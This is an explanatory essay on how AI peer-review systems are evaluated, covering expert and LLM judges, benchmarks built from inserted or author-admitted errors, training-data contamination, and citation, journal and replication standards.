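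Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In 37 cases, an AI reviewer said something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-pollution study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the study's methods described a correction, with an equation. Kim and colleagues think such mistakes occur because an AI working through many files has to summarise earlier material and loses details. The scientists also complained that the three AI reviewers repeated one another (28 comments) and wrote vague or wordy reviews (24).

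The strengths mostly involved tedious work. The most common were statistical and methodological rigour (45 of 132 comments) and reading the authors' code (28). GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its algorithm and code and found that a reader couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist who judged this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long.

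The CERN example is also a reason to be cautious about this method. Someone from outside particle physics might reply that the field *should* publish enough for others to reproduce its results. A specialist who applies the field's norms will mark an AI down for questioning them, even when the norms are bad. Fresh experts can correct one reviewer's mistake, but they had the same training as the reviewers and probably overlook many of the same problems.

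### How often two judges agree

Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms, from 27 papers. They agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases, on evidence in 88.0% and on significance in 59.9%. The first two figures are high largely because the scientists approved nearly everything. Cohen's kappa was only 0.28 for correctness, 0.12 for evidence and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a measure less affected by lopsided answers, which gives 0.82, 0.86 and 0.44.

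Neither measure directly shows whether two scientists reject the same criticisms, which is the more practical question, but readers can work this out from the published agreement rates and sample sizes.

| Verdicts on correctness | Human criticisms | AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists said correct | 470 | 273 |
| They disagreed | 87 | 42 |
| Both said incorrect | 11 | 25 |

When one scientist rejected a human criticism, the other agreed only about 20% of the time, compared with about 54% for AI criticisms. A single scientist's rejection of a human criticism is therefore weak evidence against it. Having three people judge each criticism and then discuss their differences, as Ryu and colleagues did, should help a good deal, but it takes three times as much work.

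The AI reviewers' disadvantage on correctness may also be larger than the averages show. Individual scientists rejected 13.5% of these AI criticisms and 9.6% of the human ones on average, but both scientists rejected 7.4% of the AI criticisms and 1.9% of the human ones, a ratio of nearly four to one. If scientists sometimes reject good criticisms by mistake, those mistakes raise both of the individual rates and make the AI and human reviewers look more alike. But both scientists knew which criticisms came from an AI, so a shared distrust of AI could produce the same pattern.

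Random disagreement of this kind mostly averages out over hundreds of criticisms, so it couldn't easily have created GPT-5.2's lead on the composite. A systematic preference could have. Significance contributes most to that lead, and it is also the scale on which personal taste seems to matter most.

### Longer reviews, higher ratings

An experiment at NeurIPS 2022 found one such preference. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, took ten reviews and lengthened them from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding any information. They repeated the summary, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the multiple-choice answers as sentences. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers and chairs, none of whom had handled the reviewed papers, to rate either the original or the padded version of a review.

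The padded reviews scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale, and the originals scored 3.73. The padding had the largest effect on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, which rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new.

The AI criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study were long and full of quotations, so the same preference could have raised their ratings, especially for evidence. The parallel is inexact because Goldberg and colleagues' participants rated whole reviews, and because a relevant quotation supports a criticism in a way that a copied abstract doesn't. Some of Kim and colleagues' scientists also disliked the AI reviewers' wordiness. A new study could settle this by rewriting every criticism in the same short format before anyone judges it, much as Xu and colleagues did before calculating their scores. The rewriting would also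 hide which criticisms came from an AI.

Goldberg and colleagues collected another 24,638 ratings of reviews at the same conference. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better in 28–32% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted the model that Cortes and Lawrence had used for papers, and estimated that the judgment that raters share accounts for about a third of the variation in a single outsider's ratings. Judging a review therefore seems about as unreliable as judging a paper.

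Even so, outsiders are better judges than authors. Authors rated reviews recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher than reviews of the same paper recommending rejection, even when the two were similar in length and other people considered them about equally good. Other raters showed no strong trend like this. Some evidence also suggests that ratings of reviews reflect more than taste. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and reviews that reported more of the flaws tended to score somewhat higher.

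Agreement between experts doesn't show how often they are right. To measure that in a study like Kim and colleagues', researchers could include some criticisms they already know to be right or wrong, and count how many the experts judge correctly.

### Replacing the expert with a language model

Experts take several minutes per verdict, which is too slow to repeat for every new model, so researchers have tried using an LLM as the judge. Ryu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 against their students' verdicts. Agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4. Among short claims without supporting reasons, two of the models identified none of the misinformed ones. The models were given the main paper's text and tables but no figures or appendices. Newer models would probably do better.

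Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and inexpensive model, judge human and AI reviews of 600 conference papers. To check the model's judgments, 15 senior researchers re-scored the same material for 25 of the papers.

| What the model and the researchers judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which aspect of the paper a statement concerns | 78.4% | 0.688 |
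| Whether a criticism is valid | 78.2% | – |
| How severe a flaw is | 100% within one step | 0.330 |
| Whether earlier literature supports a claim about novelty | 75.7% within one step | 0.332 |
| How constructive a comment is (five scales) | 87.4–99.5% within one step | 0.122–0.492 |

Phan and colleagues conclude that the disagreements are only minor boundary cases, but their figures don't support this very well. They describe two levels of severity, critical and minor, so any two answers are within one step of each other. The constructiveness scales have only three levels, so even random answers would often be that close.

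The validity figure is weaker than it looks, too. Phan and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.880 for valid criticisms. F1 combines precision and coverage, and it ignores criticisms that both sides reject. If 78.2% agreement and an F1 of 0.880 describe the same set of criticisms, the model and the researchers can have agreed on rejecting hardly any of them. In that case, the check provides almost no evidence that the model can recognise an unsound criticism, which is the main purpose of a judge.

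PRISM's results are also a little too good, because the model found no invalid critical flaw in any review, human or AI. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rejected 14–18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, even though those reviewers had instructions to report only significant problems.

Kim and colleagues tested newer LLM judges on the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness in 87.9% of cases, slightly more than the scientists agreed with each other. But the scientists rated about 89% of them as correct, so a judge that marked every criticism as correct would have done about as well.

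The PeerReview Bench scores are more informative because readers can compare them with the scientists' verdicts on the same AI models. Both columns below are meant to show the share of criticisms that pass on all three scales.

| AI reviewer | Scientists | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark uses 78 of the 82 papers and a slightly newer version of the reviewing software, but these changes are unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap. The LLM judge was apparently much more lenient than the scientists, and Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms as one of its failings. The team reports the same kind of score on the website of its own reviewing tool, CMU Paper Reviewer. The site's *Expert Annotation Study* gives the tool a precision of 95.5%, compared with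 59.8% and 57.6% for two other services.

The LLM judge was more lenient towards some AI reviewers than others. Its scores exceeded the scientists' by 29 points for GPT-5.2 but by only 3 for Gemini, so researchers can't rely on it to rank the reviewers, or fix its scores by subtracting the same amount from each. Adjusting for each reviewer would require specialists to judge a sample of criticisms from every new one, which is part of the work the LLM judge was supposed to save.

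## The view that the standard should come from outside the reviews

Researchers don't need anyone's opinion of a criticism if they already know what is wrong with the paper. Suppose a published correction to the tutoring study shows that one table swapped the tutored and untutored groups. Researchers can check whether an AI reviewer noticed the swap in the original version, whatever the evaluators thought of the paper.

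Researchers can get such facts mainly by inserting errors into papers, collecting papers whose authors have admitted a mistake, or waiting to see which journal accepts a paper, how often others cite it and whether its findings hold up.

### Inserting errors with a language model

The *BMJ* experiments tested human reviewers with hand-made errors, and the reviewers found about a quarter to a third of them. Early tests of AI were similar but smaller. According to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah put one error into each of 13 computer-science papers, and language models found 7 of the errors.

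Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, automated the process and applied it to 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics:

1. A program scans the paper's source file for equations, theorems, proofs, and paragraphs that make claims or describe experiments.
2. Gemini 3 Flash Preview picks some of these passages, aiming for 20 per paper. It rewrites each one to make it wrong and explains how a careful reader could tell from the paper alone.
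3. A program discards edits that change nothing, overlap or break the typesetting.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each edit with related passages elsewhere in the paper and discards any that look like typos or aren't really errors.
5. The surviving edits go into the paper.

The errors fall into four categories. Surface errors are small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign. False claims include theorems missing a necessary condition. For example, a continuous function on a compact set is bounded, but the statement is false without the word "compact". Reasoning errors include circular arguments and proofs that skip a case. Experimental errors include reversing cause and effect, and p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result).

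An AI reviewer gets credit for an error if one of its comments quotes the altered passage and an LLM judge decides that the comment explains the same error. The table shows the share of errors each system found in 24 of the papers with the best model tested for that system. Reviewer3 is a commercial service that doesn't disclose its model.

| System | All | Experimental | Claims | Reasoning | Surface |
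|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview (GPT-5.5) | 71.6% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| Single prompt (GPT-5.5) | 59.8% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5% | 35.4% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| 'coarse (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 20.7% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 40.0% | 16.0% |

OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, which probably helps it notice contradictions between distant passages. Chenhao Tan, one of its developers, is also an author of the benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues didn't run 'coarse on GPT-5.5, so it found fewer errors partly because it used a weaker model. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAIReview found 55.8% of the errors and a single prompt found 31.0%, both well above 'coarse.

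A low score here may also reflect a decision to make few comments. Reviewer3 and coarse report only their five to ten most important points. If all 20 intended errors survived the checks, a system that made ten comments, each about one error, could find at most half of them.

The researchers checked 40 of the inserted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. A reviewer that found every valid error and nothing else would therefore score well below 100%. Together, the six models, each running in OpenAIReview, found 83.3% of the inserted errors.

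### False alarms in papers with inserted errors

These percentages only measure coverage. Nguyen and colleagues leave precision to future work because only experts could tell whether a comment on an unaltered passage is a false alarm or identifies a real flaw.

Some evidence on false alarms comes from a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, with 407 likes and 283 dislikes. An LLM judge classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms and another 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the overall rate of false alarms can't be estimated from these figures.

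*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that addresses the problem more directly. The AI reviews four versions of each paper, one unaltered and three with four inserted errors each. Its comments on the unaltered version provide an estimate of false positives. The design also keeps the number of errors per version closer to that of an ordinary paper. But the unaltered version may contain real mistakes, and if the AI finds one, it could count as a false positive.

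The unaltered version is more useful for checking apparent successes. If the AI makes the same objection to a passage before and after the alteration, it probably didn't detect the inserted error.

### How closely inserted errors resemble natural ones

Inserted errors tend to contradict something else in the paper. The procedure of Nguyen and colleagues encourages this, because the model that writes the errors has to make them detectable from the paper alone, and the model that checks them looks for conflicts with other passages. Real authors who misunderstand a statistical method often apply the misunderstanding consistently, so the abstract, tables and conclusions agree with one another but are all wrong. A reviewer has to know the method to find that error, because comparing passages won't reveal it.

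Nguyen and colleagues raise the related concern that language models may notice these errors easily because language models wrote and checked them. If so, 71.6% could overstate how well AI reviewers find the errors that experts care about most. Testing the same system on inserted and natural errors in the same field would show how large this effect is.

Omissions seem especially hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. He had created all seven of the errors that every system missed by deleting information instead of adding a mistake. In the tutoring example, the paper that omits the fact that a third of the children left is the more dangerous one. Litvak notes that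 nobody knows how his mix of errors compares with the mix in real papers. He also didn't measure false positives.

Detection rates can be much lower when the AI writes an ordinary review instead of a list of problems. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers from a dataset by Dycke and Gurevych (2026). Each paper had one error in a finding, result or conclusion, and the AI got credit only if its review listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. The best system got credit for 27% of the papers. In some of the failures, the system had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

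The systems in that test used smaller or less capable models than GPT-5.5, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, an editor sees only the finished review, so if an AI reviewer finds an error but leaves it out, the editor is no better off than if it had missed the error.

### Errors that authors have admitted

Natural errors are more realistic, but someone has to establish that they are errors. The most convincing evidence is an admission by the authors, who seldom have a reason to confess to a mistake they didn't make.

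Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a preprint website, because of critical errors. They kept 1,225 whose withdrawal notices named a specific error that a reader could find in the manuscript, which excluded problems such as bugs in code and unreliable raw data. They tested five models on 245 of these papers, about half of them in mathematics.

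Each model could report up to five problems per paper. It succeeded if two LLM judges, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that one of these problems matched the authors' explanation. The best model was o3, which found the admitted error in 48.2% of papers when given PDFs and 50.6% when given source files wherever available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in only 11.0% of papers when given PDFs, largely because it reported no problems in 64.9% of papers.

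The results depended heavily on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, o3 would have been credited with finding the error in 80.4% of papers, compared with 50.2% if o3 had judged its own reviews. In one case, a withdrawal notice mentioned an error in equation 13, and the AI reviewer had criticised an equation without a number. Gemini rated this as "extremely likely" to be equation 13.

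SPOT, a benchmark from the same month, covers more fields and more kinds of error. To build it, Son, Hong and colleagues (*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, 2025) combined withdrawn preprints with papers discussed on PubPeer, a site where readers post criticisms of published work. They kept only errors that the papers' own authors had explicitly acknowledged, which left 91 errors in 83 papers. Of these, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 were inconsistencies in the data.

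The best model was again o3, but its recall was 21.1%, less than half of its result on the withdrawn preprints. It found none of the duplicated images, which explains part of the difference. On the 48 errors that a reader could find without the figures, its recall was 34.6%. SPOT also required the AI to locate the error correctly. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors were in the test and how strict the matching was.

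### Newer systems on SPOT

The best later result comes from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), which uses 29 equation and proof errors selected from SPOT's mathematics and computer-science papers. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into segments and gives the harder ones more computing time, found 89.7%.

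Jayaram and colleagues list these figures next to the original 21.1%, which exaggerates the progress. The older figure covers all 91 errors, including those in images. On SPOT's equation and proof errors alone, o3 found 62.6% when allowed four attempts. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because PAT also makes many attempts at each paper. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more flexible grader, and they warn that the numbers aren't directly comparable. With only 29 errors, the 95% confidence interval for PAT's result runs from about 74% to 96%. PAT is probably better than the 2025 models at finding mathematical errors, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

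### Errors that nobody has reported

A withdrawal notice explains why the authors withdrew the paper, but it doesn't list everything wrong with the paper. If an AI reports ten problems and one matches the notice, the other nine could be false alarms, real errors or a mix, so the AI's precision could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

Son and colleagues count every report that doesn't match an admitted error as false, which gives o3 a precision of 6.1%. They argue that models are very unlikely to find real errors outside the list, based on a close examination of two papers in which experts checked the reports of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the experts found a real unlisted error, a surface area in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. Finding one such error in two papers gives little reason to assume that the lists are complete.

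The withdrawn preprints show how much the assumption matters. In the test with PDFs, o3 reported about 1,180 problems and found the admitted error in 118 papers, so counting only the admitted errors gives a precision of about 10%. When Zhang and Abernethy instead had their two LLM judges assess each report against the paper, the estimate rose to 29.5%. Gemini's verdicts alone would have given 55.0%. Zhang and Abernethy call the 29.5% a rough estimate because they had no correct answers to check it against.

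Unreported errors seem to be common. Authors could use PAT before the submission deadlines of two computer-science conferences. Of the 733 authors who answered a survey at the machine-learning conference ICML, 35.4% said PAT had found a significant theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, 11.6% of 124 respondents said the same. Authors who found a serious error may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower rate would leave many real errors for an AI to find in supposedly clean papers. False alarms were also common, as only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

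Jayaram and colleagues suggest that if arXiv had run a single AI check on each submission, it would have caught more than half of the errors they tested in advance. This assumes that the submitting authors would have recognised the right warning, which the paper elsewhere says can be hard. If a model reports ten problems per run and has a 10% chance per run of finding a critical error, someone has to read about 100 reported problems to find one critical error.

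Coverage of admitted errors may also overstate coverage of all errors. People have already found the errors in these collections, so those errors are probably easier to notice than the ones still undetected in the literature.

### Answers in the training data

Withdrawal notices, corrections and PubPeer comments are public, so a model's training data may include the answer. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that models identified 12–18% of high-profile retracted articles as retracted, and wrongly labelled 0.1% of non-retracted articles the same way. The models evidently learned of some retractions in training. That information may not include which equation is wrong, but it could lead a model to check the paper more closely.

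Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search so that models could not find the withdrawal notices. They consider memorisation unlikely because a model trains on each document only a few times, among an enormous number of others. Their argument is more plausible for an obscure preprint than for a famous retraction.

As a further precaution, Son and colleagues used only papers from 2024 onwards, but that protection stops working as models are trained on newer data. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, has a knowledge cut-off of 30 September 2024, according to The Unjournal. Information about SPOT's errors is also online, so some of the improvement since 2025 could come from memorisation. PAT can also search Google while preparing its final report and might find a withdrawal notice, unless the researchers blocked such pages.

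*Beyond Imitation* (2026), which presents another benchmark of inserted errors, argues that an AI can't find these errors by searching the web, because nobody has written about them. But the original paper may be online, and an AI could compare the two versions. *Beyond Imitation* concedes that its benchmark isn't completely safe from deliberate exploitation. For natural errors, the safest test would use papers whose errors became known after the model's training ended.

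### Citations and conference decisions

Testing an AI reviewer on known errors can't show whether it can tell a good paper from a bad one. Nguyen and colleagues test this ability by counting the reviewer's comments, assuming that weaker papers should receive more. They chose papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, so that citations had time to accumulate, and formed high- and low-quality groups in four ways. Their measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of high–low pairs in which the weaker paper receives more comments, which is the AUC of the comment counts.

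The table shows the results for OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, which read the first ten pages of each paper.

| Standard | High-quality group | Low-quality group | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Most citations per year | Rejected and never published elsewhere | 87% |
| Conference | Accepted with an award, talk or spotlight | Rejected | 66% |
| Reviewers | Highest average review scores | Lowest average review scores | 94% |
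| Composite | Award or talk, with high citations and scores | Rejected, never published, with low scores | 84% |

Over all four standards, accuracy was 83.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 91%. However, most of the comparisons are between extremes, and an editor's hard decisions are about papers in the middle. The conference standard is the least extreme, and its confidence interval runs from 40% to 89%, so its result could be due to chance. Each group contained only ten papers in this part of the study.

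The count also doesn't measure whether the comments are right. Reviewer3 was 80% accurate overall but found only 26.5% of the inserted errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a single prompt was equally accurate, found 31.0% of the errors and averaged fewer than four comments per paper. A system can apparently sort papers fairly well while missing most of their errors.

### How reviews influence later outcomes

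All four standards depend on human reviews. Review scores define the reviewer standard, and the other three use rejected papers as their low-quality group. The community standard uses citations, but only to choose the good papers. An AI reviewer can do well by agreeing with the people who made the decisions, as with the AUC figures for ICLR.

Using citations alone as the standard wouldn't remove the problem, because acceptance probably increases citations. An accepted paper gets a presentation and a place in the proceedings, and readers may take the conference's name as a sign of quality. If an AI shares reviewers' preference for confident prose, it will predict acceptance and, through acceptance, citations.

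Comparing only accepted papers would remove much of this effect. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no relationship between human reviewers' quality scores and citations among accepted papers. An AI reviewer whose scores predicted citations better would be measuring something that the human scores didn't capture. But the papers would have to be newer than the model's training data, because a model trained in 2025 was probably trained on many later papers that praise the best-known work from 2021.

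It isn't clear that citations measure quality better than expert opinion does. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, report that in most fields ChatGPT's quality scores correlate more strongly with human judgments than some citation-based indicators do. People who consider human judgment a good standard should therefore hesitate to replace it with those indicators, while those who don't need a reason to trust the indicators that doesn't depend on agreement with human judgment.

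### Predicting the journal

Economists often treat the journal that publishes a paper as a sign of its quality. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) reports a language model's 27,090 evaluations of 9,030 versions of economics papers. The papers came from top, middle and low-ranked journals or were written by AI, and the versions varied in the authors' affiliation, reputation and gender. The study concludes that the model distinguishes quality effectively but is biased. If journals share some of its biases, a test based on journal rank would reward the model for those biases.

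The Unjournal's evaluators predict the tier of journal that will publish a paper, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5 Pro made the same predictions, each with a 90% credible interval. Klotzbücher and colleagues hope to compare the human and AI predictions with the journals that eventually publish the papers, which they describe as verifiable outcomes, "not statements about the 'true quality' of the paper". *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, the project's website, calls these outcomes an "external ground-truth". They are one for the forecasts, but not for the papers' quality.

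An advantage of forecasts is that researchers can check how often the intervals contain the actual result. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the actual tier for only 27 of 45 papers, or 60%, the forecaster is overconfident. The intervals also have to be reasonably narrow, because an interval from 0 to 5 would always be right. The Unjournal proposes spending $10,000–20,000 on incentives for forecasts with checkable answers, including payments to expert forecasters on sites such as Metaculus to predict journal tiers and citations.

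The comparison has practical problems too. Some of the papers date from 2017, so GPT-5 Pro's training data may include where they were published. Predictions about papers that The Unjournal evaluates in future would avoid this, but economics journals can take years to publish a paper. An editor might also read The Unjournal's public evaluation before deciding, and the forecast could then help bring about the outcome.

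### Replication

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the finding holds. Unlike acceptance or citations, its result doesn't depend on whether reviewers liked the original paper. An AI reviewer could predict which findings will replicate, and researchers could compare its predictions with the results. None of the benchmarks described above makes this comparison.

Replication is also an imperfect standard. A replication with 80% statistical power misses a real effect one time in five, so a failure doesn't prove that the original was wrong. A replication can also succeed because it repeats the original's bias, for example if weaker pupils leave the second tutoring programme before the final test, as they did in the first. Replications are expensive, and they make little sense for a mathematical proof or a historical study.

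### Importance and originality

Human reviewers spend much of their effort on matters that error-finding tests don't cover. Nguyen and colleagues compared the official reviews of 70 conference papers with the comments of three AI systems. Humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other concerns affecting the whole paper. On average, they raised about nine such concerns per paper that none of the AI systems mentioned. The AI systems wrote a disproportionate share of the comments on experiments, claims and mathematics, which are the subjects that tests with inserted errors cover.

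A similar test for originality would be hard to build. A researcher could delete a paper's citation of the closest earlier work and rewrite the introduction to present the idea as new. An AI reviewer that knew the earlier work should object. But this would test the reviewer's knowledge of the literature, not its ability to judge whether a paper adds enough to the earlier work it properly cites. Citation counts come closer to measuring importance, but they take years to accumulate and are also higher for fashionable topics and famous authors.
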